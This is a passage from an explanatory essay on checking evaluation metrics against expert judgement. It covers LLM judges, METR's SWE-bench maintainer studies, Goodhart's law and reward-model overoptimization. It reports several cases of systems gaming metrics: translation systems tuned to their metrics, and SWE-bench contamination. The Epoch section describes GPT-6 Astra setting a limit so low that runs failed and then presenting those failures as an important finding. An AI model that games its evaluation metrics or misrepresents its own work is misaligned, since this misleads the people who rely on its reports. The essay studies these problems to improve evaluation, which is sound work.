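4. The disagreement is systematic, and large enough to change the decision that depends on the metric.

If one of the four premises is false, the metric may still be bad for reasons the comparison didn't test. Even if all four are true, they show only that the metric is unfit for one particular decision, because validity depends on how the metric is used.

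### Checking the premises

Experts often judge more than the criterion covers. A librarian may fail an answer for being curt when the criterion is completeness. To find out how often this happens, the evaluator can ask for a written reason with every rejection, then count only the rejections whose reasons fall under the criterion. If ten of the 26 rejections are about tone, only 16 count against the judge.

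Experts may also have less information than the metric uses. Suppose the librarians work from a spreadsheet that cuts answers off at 200 characters. They will fail answers that give the fee in the last sentence, while the judge, which received the full text, correctly passes them. To check for this, the evaluator can show the librarians the full text of about 20 disputed answers, along with the reader's question and the library's written rules, and count how many verdicts change.

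Even a perfect metric will disagree with inconsistent experts, so agreement has a ceiling. If the librarians regrade some answers, the evaluator can estimate how many disputes their slips could explain. The evaluator can also check the direction of the disputes. About 60% of the library's answers are good, so if the librarians slipped at random, roughly 60% of their slips would fail a good answer and 40% would pass a bad one. A split of 26 to two is far too lopsided to come from random slips. On a set where 95% of the answers are good, though, nearly all random slips would fall on good answers, and a lopsided split would prove little.

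The last premise is too strict for some uses, because random errors also matter when a library uses the judge to hold back individual answers. The simplest check is to make the decision again using the experts' verdicts instead of the metric's. The judge passed 70% of the 200 answers and the librarians passed 58%. If the library's target is 65%, it would accept the assistant based on the judge's verdicts but reject it based on the librarians'. If the target is 50%, it would accept the assistant either way.

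### Four explanations and their repairs

A disagreement can come from a fault in the metric, the experts or the criterion, and each calls for a different repair.

| Explanation | Sign that points to it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The metric omits something | The experts' reasons keep naming a quality that no part of the score measures | Add a check for that quality, or claim less for the score |
| The metric rewards something irrelevant | The disputes follow a feature such as length; changing only that feature moves the score but not the experts' verdicts | Remove the feature's influence, or hold it constant |
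| The experts erred | They change their verdicts when they see the evidence | Correct the verdicts and leave the metric alone |
| The criterion was badly stated | Experts disagree with one another, and each can defend a verdict from the wording | Rewrite the criterion and grade again before changing the metric |

Several of these can be true at once. Suppose a senior librarian reads the 26 answers that only the judge passed. Fourteen leave out that readers must renew before the card expires, and the judge passed them because nobody had put that fact on its list. Six confidently state a wrong fee, and the judge catches the same mistake when someone rewrites the answer in a hesitant tone. Four are right, and the librarians had remembered the old £3 fee. The last two say "bring your passport", and the criterion doesn't settle whether naming one accepted document is enough.

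Correcting the four mistakes raises the librarians' pass rate to 60%, ten points below the judge's. If the library also sides with the judge on both passport answers, the gap narrows to nine points, so expert error and vague wording explain only a small part of it. The missing fact accounts for more than half of the 26 disputes and is the easiest fault to fix.

Rereading only the disputed answers makes the metric look better with every correction. The judge and the librarians agreed on 172 of the 200 answers, or 86%. After the four corrections, agreement rises to 88%. But if the judge made the same £3 mistake as the librarians on four other answers, nobody would reread them, because the verdicts match. Correcting the librarians' verdicts on those answers too would bring agreement back to 86%. The senior librarian should therefore also read a random sample of undisputed answers, without knowing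 which answers are disputed.

### Code that passes its tests

METR's 2025 *Research Update* compared test results with reviewers' judgements of whether the code was ready to merge, using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% (±19 points) of its attempts. METR's researchers then read the agent's work on 15 of the tasks and judged that none of it was ready to merge.

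The reviewers accepted none of the 15 changes, but this is weaker evidence against the tests than it sounds. Eleven of the changes had also failed the tests, so the reviewers and the tests disagreed only on the other four. If maintainers would accept half of all changes that pass their tests, they would still refuse four in a row one time in 16. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and they judged the changes by comparing them with the human solutions.

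Their reasons are more useful than the count. All four changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four mergeable, while the original human work took an average of 1.3 hours per task across the 15 tasks. By that rough estimate, a change that nobody would merge as it stood could still save a programmer most of the time.

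In March 2026, METR published a larger study with real maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects in which a solution counts as correct if it passes an automated grader built from tests. Four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 of the problems. They reviewed the changes on GitHub, as is normal, and METR didn't tell them where each one came from. They either accepted a change or asked for revisions and gave their main reason for not accepting it.

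The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 100% means "accepted as often as merged human work". On average, the models' pass rate on the tests exceeded their acceptance rate by 34.9 points before this adjustment and by 24.2 points (standard error 2.7) after it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' solutions passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment.

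The gap counts only work that the tests wrongly passed, because METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every change that failed the tests. To check this assumption, maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one problem (3.7%). Correcting for this made little difference. But a sample of 27 is compatible with a rate as high as 19%, and METR did not pick the 31 changes at random. At 19%, maintainers would accept about eight more solutions in every hundred, and the unadjusted gap would still be 27 points, down from 35.

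### What the maintainers objected to

METR sorted the refusals by main reason: poor code quality, breaking other code, or failure to solve the problem. The rest had no recorded reason. These reasons point to different faults in the benchmark. SWE-bench's tests don't measure readability or a project's conventions, so a refusal over quality means the tests omit something maintainers care about. Checking scope and code quality, as FrontierCode does, is one way to fix this. When a change passes the tests without solving the problem, the tests are poor at measuring what they are supposed to measure, and the fix is to write better ones.

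The reasons for failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its changes passed the tests but didn't work. Maintainers accepted only slightly more of Claude Opus 4's solutions than 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its solutions moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. A developer who saw only the test results would have missed much of this.

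Whether these refusals count against the benchmark depends on the criterion. All of them do if the criterion is whether the maintainer would merge the patch, but if it is whether the patch fixes the reported problem, only refusals for broken or ineffective code count, not those over style. Many readers implicitly apply the broader criterion when they take a SWE-bench score of 60% to mean that a model can solve 60% of real problems. METR designed the study to test that reading.

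The maintainers had slightly less information than usual, because the automated checks that normally run on every change don't work on old versions of a project. METR told them that the changes had passed an automated grader and asked them to do their best without the checks. They could have missed faults that the checks would have caught, in which case the true gap is larger. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, the one fault that all four test-passing changes had in 2025, which again favours the models.

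Maintainers saw several solutions to the same problem in successive rounds, so they might have become stricter or more lenient as they went. METR found no sign of this. With the model and the problem held constant, the acceptance rate rose by 1.6 points per round, with a standard error of 3.7.

### How far to trust the adjustment

Dividing by 0.68 applies the Rogan–Gladen correction, treating the maintainers as the imperfect test. This assumes their sensitivity is 68% and their specificity is 100%, but neither figure is well established.

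The 68% comes from 47 changes, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. METR left this uncertainty out of its intervals, and the table shows how much it matters. The first two gaps are METR's, and the others are calculated from the same acceptance rates under different assumptions.

| Assumption about the maintainers | Gap between tests and maintainers |
|---|---|
| Every refusal was justified | 34.9 points |
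| They accept 68% of good changes and no bad ones | 24.2 points |
| They accept 55% of good changes and no bad ones | about 16 points |
| They accept 81% of good changes and no bad ones | about 30 points |
| They accept 68% of good changes and 10% of bad ones that pass the tests | about 28 points |

The adjustment also counts every refusal of a merged human change as a mistake. Some refusals may be justified, because a project's standards can rise over the years or because the person who merged the change was lenient. AI-written changes ought to meet today's standards too, so to the extent that the refusals are justified, the unadjusted gap is the better figure. However, the human changes are in the projects' public code, so a maintainer could have recognised one and accepted it for that reason. The true acceptance rate for unfamiliar good work would then be below 68%, and the adjusted gap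 would be too large.

Having two maintainers independently review the same changes would have helped to separate these possibilities. For scikit-learn, the only project with two maintainers, METR divided the changes between them at random. This saved time, but how often two current maintainers would agree remains unknown, because the study compared them only with their projects' past decisions.

The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being mergeable, and they put 85% of the human changes at 80% or more. When METR counted every change at that level as a success, the pass rate on the tests was still 23.8 points higher than the maintainers' rate before any adjustment. The maintainers' fussiness over final details therefore explains part of the original gap, but a good deal of it remains unexplained.

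The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but none of these assumptions removes it, and it appeared in all three projects. After adjustment it was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest, so subtracting 24 points from a test score won't reliably give the acceptance rate for a particular project.

### Which uses the gap rules out

For these five models, the test score was unsuitable for estimating how many problems an agent can solve in a single attempt. METR claims no more than that, because the agents couldn't respond to feedback as a human programmer would, and better prompting might fix many of the style faults. METR also doesn't deny that benchmarks are useful for comparing models.

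The evidence on progress over time is much weaker. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be zero. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the pass rate. If the gap is constant, the tests overestimate what models can do but accurately measure how fast they improve.

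The same disagreement can look larger or smaller depending on the units. METR also calculated time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the test results and about eight minutes based on the maintainers' judgements. That difference would matter a lot to someone deciding which tasks to give an agent. But most of the benchmark's problems fall within a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extrapolate, and the horizons are less certain than the acceptance rates.

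The study's newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and much stronger models have come out since, so we can't tell from its figures how many of a current model's changes a maintainer would refuse. The figures are still a good reason to ask maintainers again before relying on the tests.

### The same models on different tasks

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also gives models the kind of work its staff do, and people grade the results by the standard they would apply to an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index, but the human grades averaged 82% for Fable and 65% for Astra.

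This resembles METR's result but is much weaker evidence against the metric, because the experts judged different outputs from those the index is based on. METR's maintainers read the same changes that had passed the tests. Epoch's graders read charts, reports and research plans, while the index summarises how the models did on benchmark problems. The graders and the index could both be right, since one model may be better at Epoch's kind of work and the other at something else in the index.

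Some evidence supports that reading. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down the index for two earlier models. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167, and a single total hides such differences. The newer models ranked in a different order on a third set of tasks, the 206 professional tasks that Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, from fields including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering.

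Chance may also play a part. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the previous round of hand grading, in October, when six models each had one attempt at 11 tasks. Suppose the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. Over 11 tasks, their average difference then has a margin of error of about 15 points, so a gap of 17 would be barely distinguishable from zero. In the October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%, although the index put Astra ahead by 169 to 166. In both rounds, the OpenAI model did worse against its Claude rival on Epoch's tasks than on the index. That could be due to a flaw in the index or a feature of the tasks.

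The hand grades also depend on the choice of score. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that 65% is the share of rubric items that a model's work met, and that Epoch would reject or send back every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra passed any task in November, so they tie at zero on a pass/fail score, and the 17-point gap matters only to someone who values partly finished work.

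To test the index, Epoch's staff could grade a sample of the models' benchmark answers. If their grades ranked the two models differently from the automatic scores on those answers, the scoring would be at fault. If the rankings matched, the benchmarks would contain the wrong tasks for predicting work at Epoch. Fixing that would require adding tasks that resemble the work, since new scoring rules wouldn't help.

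Grading with a language model would have introduced a bias of its own, since Hong found that the models rated their own output above better human work.

### Rewards for wording and for length

Two older disagreements show how evaluators found that a metric was rewarding something irrelevant, and what they did about it.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that researchers relied too heavily on the text-overlap metric BLEU. They showed that a better BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. One of their two counterexamples was a rule-based system, which builds sentences from dictionaries and hand-written grammar. BLEU underrated it compared with human judges. The competing statistical systems had learned their phrases from existing human translations, so they were more likely to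 use the same words as a reference translation, which raised their BLEU scores whether or not they conveyed the meaning better.

Callison-Burch and colleagues pointed out that researchers had dismissed some lines of work because they couldn't raise the BLEU score. Their argument doesn't rule out using BLEU to compare two versions of the same translation system, since both versions probably have a similar style, which would raise or lower their scores by about the same amount.

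Padó, Galley and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating MT output with entailment technology*, cited the complaint as evidence that BLEU's correlation with human ratings was often low for the best systems of the time. They tried a metric based on entailment, which checks whether the meaning of one sentence follows from another, so that a correct paraphrase need not lose marks. Metrics that compare wording are still in use, though, and one of them, chrF, had good results in the 2026 translation contest.

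Many LLM judges prefer longer answers, so length became a new irrelevant influence on scores. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a language model chooses between a system's answer and a fixed baseline answer to the same instruction. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues prompted the baseline model to be either concise or detailed. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one, though the model's knowledge was the same.

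To repair the benchmark, they fitted a model that predicts the judge's choice from several things, including the difference in length, and then calculated what the win rate would be if that difference were zero. The same two instructions now moved the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

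That rise is good evidence that length had distorted the ranking, but the voters were expressing a preference rather than checking a criterion. If they also like long answers, some of the distortion remains. The correction can also remove credit that an answer deserves. Suppose one library assistant gives all four facts in 40 words and another gives three in 25. The first answer is longer partly because it includes the fourth fact, and a correction that attributes the judge's preference to length would penalise it for including that fact. An evaluator can avoid this by using padded answers to measure the effect of length alone.

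### When the judges almost always agree

High agreement can also hide a pattern. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared three commercial products that answer questions from a customer's documents. Three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, marked each answer right or wrong against a known correct answer, and all three agreed on 98.9% of 11,080 gradings. The researchers state that they work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products.

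The remaining 1.1% is about 120 gradings. A daily usage limit on one judge accidentally revealed some disagreements by leaving 815 gradings without that judge's vote. In 12 of these, the other two judges disagreed, and a rule set in advance let one of them decide. When the missing votes came in the next day, all 12 verdicts were reversed, ten of them in favour of CustomGPT.ai.

Do Rosario and colleagues conclude that the tie-breaks had been biased against one vendor and that the full panel corrected this. But the reversals could also reflect a Claude model favoring answers from another Claude model. CustomGPT.ai's product runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the panel's Anthropic judge, Claude Sonnet 5, disagreed with the final verdict in 0.0% of gradings, so it was on the winning side of practically every split. The panel's agreement can't show which explanation is right, because all the judges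 were language models. A person with the correct answers could check the 12 disputed responses in a few minutes.

In this case the answer wouldn't affect the ranking. Wrong answers scored −4 and right ones +1, so ten reversals among roughly 1,000 answers could raise CustomGPT.ai's score in that run by at most 0.05, or by 0.017 averaged over the three runs. CustomGPT.ai finished 0.026 behind Google's product with the reversals included and would have been further behind without them. If it had finished 0.01 ahead, a dozen verdicts out of 11,080 could have determined which product ranked higher.

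## Whether agreement lasts when systems change or are tuned to the metric

Experts can only check a metric on particular systems and tasks, under particular conditions. The library's staff marked 200 answers that one assistant gave to this year's questions. If the supplier replaces the assistant's model next spring, those marks can't show whether the metric makes the same kinds of mistake on the new answers.

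Even a change in text length may affect how well a metric agrees with expert judgement. The 2024 WMT translation contest used automatic metrics to score whole paragraphs, but *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024) notes that researchers had usually tested such metrics on single sentences.

### Human-written and model-written answers

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on exam cases for German law students, which require a full written solution. GPT-5.4-mini grades the solutions using a 100-point rubric. To validate this judge, the researchers took 15 cases with three solutions each: one by a person working without AI, one by a person with AI help, and one by a language model. Three reviewers graded every solution blind.

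| Agreement between judge and reviewers | 30 human-written solutions (15 with AI help) | 15 model-written solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the reviewers' average | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Average difference, in points out of 100 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Reviewers beaten in the alternative annotator test | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Every figure is worse for the model-written solutions, which make up the benchmark's main ranking. The agreement that Nagl and colleagues report in their summary (0.76 and 0.60) comes from the human-written solutions.

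With only 15 solutions, though, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.64 runs from about 0.2 to 0.87, so the whole drop from 0.76 could be chance. The annotator test had even less data, because each reviewer had graded only 7 to 11 of the model-written solutions, while Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. For one reviewer with nine solutions, the judge was closer to the other reviewers on six and the reviewer was closer on three, but nine cases were too few for this to count as a win for the judge. For another, the judge was closer on only one of 11, which is harder to attribute to chance. The reviewers were about as consistent on model-written solutions as on unaided human ones (a reliability of 0.69 against 0.71), so lower agreement among the reviewers doesn't explain the drop.

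The clearest sign that the origin of an answer matters comes from a different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of five more models that Nagl and colleagues had grade the same solutions. It scored human-written solutions 6.8 points higher than the reviewers did, and model-written ones 18.2 points higher. The difference of 11 points is about three times its standard error. An evaluator who measured this judge's leniency on human work and subtracted it would still overrate the models by 11 points. GPT-5.4-mini matched the reviewers' scores on average for both kinds of solution, so the problem doesn't affect all judges equally.

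### Picking the best of many answers

Agreement can also fade when nothing about the system has changed, simply because someone starts choosing answers by the metric. Suppose the assistant drafts 100 answers to each question, and the library sends out the one with the highest score. Let

metric = quality + error

where quality and error are independent, follow normal distributions and each have a variance of 1. The metric then has a variance of 2 and a covariance with quality of 1, so its correlation with quality is 1 ÷ √2 = 0.71. Many evaluators would be pleased with that.

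On average, the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The metric's standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, so the winning answer scores about 3.5 on average. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.8, and the rest of its score is error. With a perfect metric, the winner's expected quality would be about 2.5.

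| Candidates | Winner's metric score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality if a rare fault affects the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

When scoring has no fault, more candidates always bring a better answer, although the score overstates the gain by a factor of two. The last column assumes that each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 20 extra points by mistake, whatever its quality. Such a mistake is rare among 10 or 100 candidates. Among 1,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one, and that candidate wins however bad it is. As a result, choosing from 1,000 candidates gives a slightly worse answer than choosing from 10.

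El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether over-optimizing a measure is merely useless or actually harmful depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. An ordinary validation sample provides little evidence about such rare errors. A fault that affects one answer in 1,000 would probably not appear among the library's 200 marked answers.

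Selecting answers by the metric also weakens the metric's correlation with quality among the selected answers. In the example without the fault, the correlation is 0.71 over all candidates but 0.38 among the tenth with the highest metric scores. If the library sends out only answers selected this way, its staff should mark those answers too.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

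The best-of-100 example without the fault is regressional. The metric is quality plus noise, so picking high scores also favours answers with positive noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this form seems the easiest to beat, because an evaluator who knows how noisy the scores are can correct for it. In the example, the correction halves every score, which doesn't change which answer wins. When some scores are noisier than others, though, correcting them can change the winner. Suppose the error variance is 1 for long answers and 0.25 for short ones, and a long answer scores 3.5 while a short one scores 2.5. Their expected qualities are 3.5 ÷ 2 = 1.75 and 2.5 ÷ 1.25 = 2, so the library should send the short one.

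The extremal form appears when selection leads outside the range where the metric tracked quality. Examples are the rare fault in the table and BBN's copied baseline, which was far wordier than any run in Voorhees's pilot. This form is harder to anticipate because ordinary answers show no sign of it.

In the causal form, the metric depends on something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a metric trained on human preferences may favour length, and a developer who selects for high scores then gets longer answers that are no better.

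In the adversarial form, someone games the metric on purpose. For example, a supplier who had learnt the library's four search phrases could paste them at the end of every answer.

### Systems trained on the metric

Developers also train models to produce answers that score well, which puts far more pressure on a metric than choosing among finished answers does. For years they have used reward models, which are metrics trained to predict human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* is the classic study of the effects of taking this training too far. It used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its judgements. As training against a proxy continued, the gold score typically rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The models in the study weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and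 the paper advises caution in applying its results to models that are.

In a newer case, the 2025 translation contest, human judges took the place of the gold model. For most language pairs, the organisers' automatic ranking combined two LLM judges with three smaller models trained on human ratings. People then rated the leading systems in 16 language pairs, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Shy-hunyuan-MT, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, came first in the automatic ranking for every pair except English to Bhojpuri. It kept first place in the human ranking for only two of those 15 pairs, tied both times. The table shows five of the 15 pairs, counting the human reference translation as an entrant.

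| From English into | Automatic place | Human place | Its human score, out of 100 | Highest human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1st | Tied 1st–4th | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Russian | 1st | 2nd | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Icelandic | 1st | 5th | 63.2 | 87.5 |
| Japanese | 1st | 8th–12th | 79.9 | 89.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1st | 11th–16th | 3.2 | 78.5 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the system's training may explain the difference. Its developers had used reinforcement learning with two metrics as the reward: a large version of XCOMET, which is trained on human ratings, and an LLM judge called GEMBA. The official automatic ranking included similar metrics, namely a smaller XCOMET and GEMBA run on two other language models. Several other systems also ranked lower under human rating than in the automatic ranking, and at least some of them had used metrics in training or to choose among candidate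 translations.

Training on metrics is a less convincing explanation for Egyptian Arabic. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the top four in the automatic ranking all scored below 4 out of 100 with human raters. Metrics that don't account for the intended language can't detect that fault, whether or not a system has been tuned to them. The exact human rankings are also uncertain, since annotators' ratings for Japanese had an average correlation of only 0.28.

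The organisers had expected some of this and warned in the 2024 preliminary ranking that systems trained with the metrics COMET or MetricX would get artificially high scores. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, gave a similar warning about systems that generate several translations and use metrics to pick one, a real case of the best-of-100 example. In both years, the organisers planned to replace the automatic ranking with a human one.

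Shy-hunyuan-MT was nevertheless the best system in 10 language pairs among "constrained" entries, which had to use openly available models of no more than 20 billion parameters. The human rankings don't include a version of it without the metric training, so they can't show how much that training helped.

### When parts of the evaluation leak

A system can also fit an evaluation too closely because its developers know, or can guess, what the evaluator will look for. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this could raise scores, using 19 report requests from a 2024 contest. Assessors had written 10 to 20 nuggets for most requests without help from a language model. An LLM judge then checked each report for those nuggets and for whether its citations supported its sentences.

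Dietz and colleagues then gave their own answer system, Crucible, different amounts of inside knowledge. Knowing the judge's instructions raised its score for citation support by 18% to 33%, and knowing the assessors' nuggets raised its nugget recall by 44% to 59%. With both, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures. They don't regard these scores as real achievements. When they compared two reports on the same topic, one written with inside knowledge and one without, they disagreed about which contained more relevant facts, although one researcher found the citations more trustworthy in the report written with inside knowledge.

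A system can predict an evaluator's questions without seeing them. Crucible lists the facts a report should contain before writing it, and it predicted one of the assessors' questions this way, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a plaintiff. Predicting what a reader needs to know is part of writing a good answer. But the evaluation can miss omissions when the same language model, or a similar one, writes both the system's list and the evaluator's. If both lists leave out that readers must renew before the card expires, every answer without that fact will look complete.

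Dietz and colleagues also entered versions of their system in the 2025 contests. In one contest, a language model checked the citations. Filtering out poorly supported ones raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and several versions scored 0.97 or more. In another contest, people checked the citations, and different versions scored 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. Dietz and colleagues conclude that the automatic check had a weakness that their system exploited. The two contests set different tasks, which could also explain part of the gap in scores. To separate the two explanations, people would have to check the same citations that the model approved.

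An earlier experiment by Clarke and Dietz shows that a metric can get worse at ranking systems even as the systems improve. It used an LLM judge's relevance labels to reorder the documents that search systems had found, and human assessors confirmed that the results were better. But the judge's ranking of the systems agreed much less with the human ranking than before, with τ falling from 0.89 to 0.63. Among the top ten systems, τ was only 0.38, which means the judge put roughly three in ten pairs in a different order from the human ranking.

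### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems on which METR compared test results with maintainers' verdicts, was a standard measure of progress until February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it and advises other developers to stop too.

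One reason was that some tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its model o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution needn't share. For example, one test called a function by a name that the problem never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

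The other reason was that models had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem's wording in certain cases.

These two faults made each other worse, because a model can recall from training a function name that it couldn't work out from the problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a setting that the problem didn't clearly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model correctly recalled which software version had introduced the setting.

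The faulty tests also mattered more as models improved. By the time of the audit, the best score was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 problems unsolved. The 82 faulty problems could account for most of those, so any further rise might have measured memory more than skill. (The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI audited the problems that models found hardest.)

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a second audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If both figures are right, at least a tenth of the tasks were broken and the best model still passed them. It could have passed some of these without memorising the solutions, because reviewers thought the main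 fault in 9.4% of tasks was lax tests, which an incomplete solution could pass.

### Telling real improvement from a higher score

Tuning to a metric is still a sensible way to improve a system if the metric is good. In the selection example without the fault, the chosen answer is much better than average, and the human assessors in Clarke and Dietz's experiment preferred the tuned results. The evaluator's job is to find out how much of a rise in the score reflects real improvement.

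Fresh expert ratings are the most direct evidence of whether a metric still agrees with expert judgement. Suppose the supplier tunes the library's assistant against the LLM judge, and the judge's pass rate rises from 70% to 90%. The library puts new questions to the old and new versions, mixes 200 answers from each, and has its staff mark them without knowing which version wrote which. If the staff's pass rate rises from 58% to 75%, a gain of 17 points with a margin of error of about 9, most of the judge's 20-point rise is probably real. If the staff's pass rate rises only to 60%, most of the judge's rise probably doesn't reflect better answers.

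Reusing the old expert marks could hide the second result. On those marks, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. If the library uses these figures to correct the new 90% pass rate, it gets (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ 0.55 = 91%, although its staff would pass only 60%. The correction fails because tuning has changed the judge's error rates. Of every 100 answers, the judge now passes 90, but only 60 are good. Even if it passes all 60, it must also pass 30 of the 40 bad ones, a specificity of 0.25.

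A second metric that the developer hasn't used for tuning costs less than a panel. If the tuned metric rises and the second one doesn't, the rise is suspect. But the second metric has to make different mistakes from the first. The translation contest combined five metrics, but some were so similar to the ones Shy-hunyuan-MT had trained on that they offered little protection. The library could pair its LLM judge with a count of readers who phone the desk after getting an answer.

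Hidden test questions mainly guard against memorised answers, which were part of the problem with SWE-bench Verified. They don't help much against a system that has learned which outputs the metric scores highly. The translation contest used newly collected texts, and Shy-hunyuan-MT still came first on the automatic scores. To guard against both problems, evaluators need to hide the scoring details as well as the questions.

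Researchers disagree about how much of an evaluation to keep private. Dietz and colleagues think publishing the judge's instructions and the nuggets carries a significant risk, and they recommend platforms where researchers can run their systems against tests they can't see. Nagl and colleagues published their rubric and their judge's instructions with the data. They accept that developers could optimise for a public benchmark, and ask developers to report the score on each part of the rubric instead of a single total. Openness lets other people find faults like those in SWE-bench's tests, but it also makes tuning to the metric easier. The library can get most of the benefits of openness and secrecy by publishing its criterion and rubric, keeping its test questions private and replacing them after each round.
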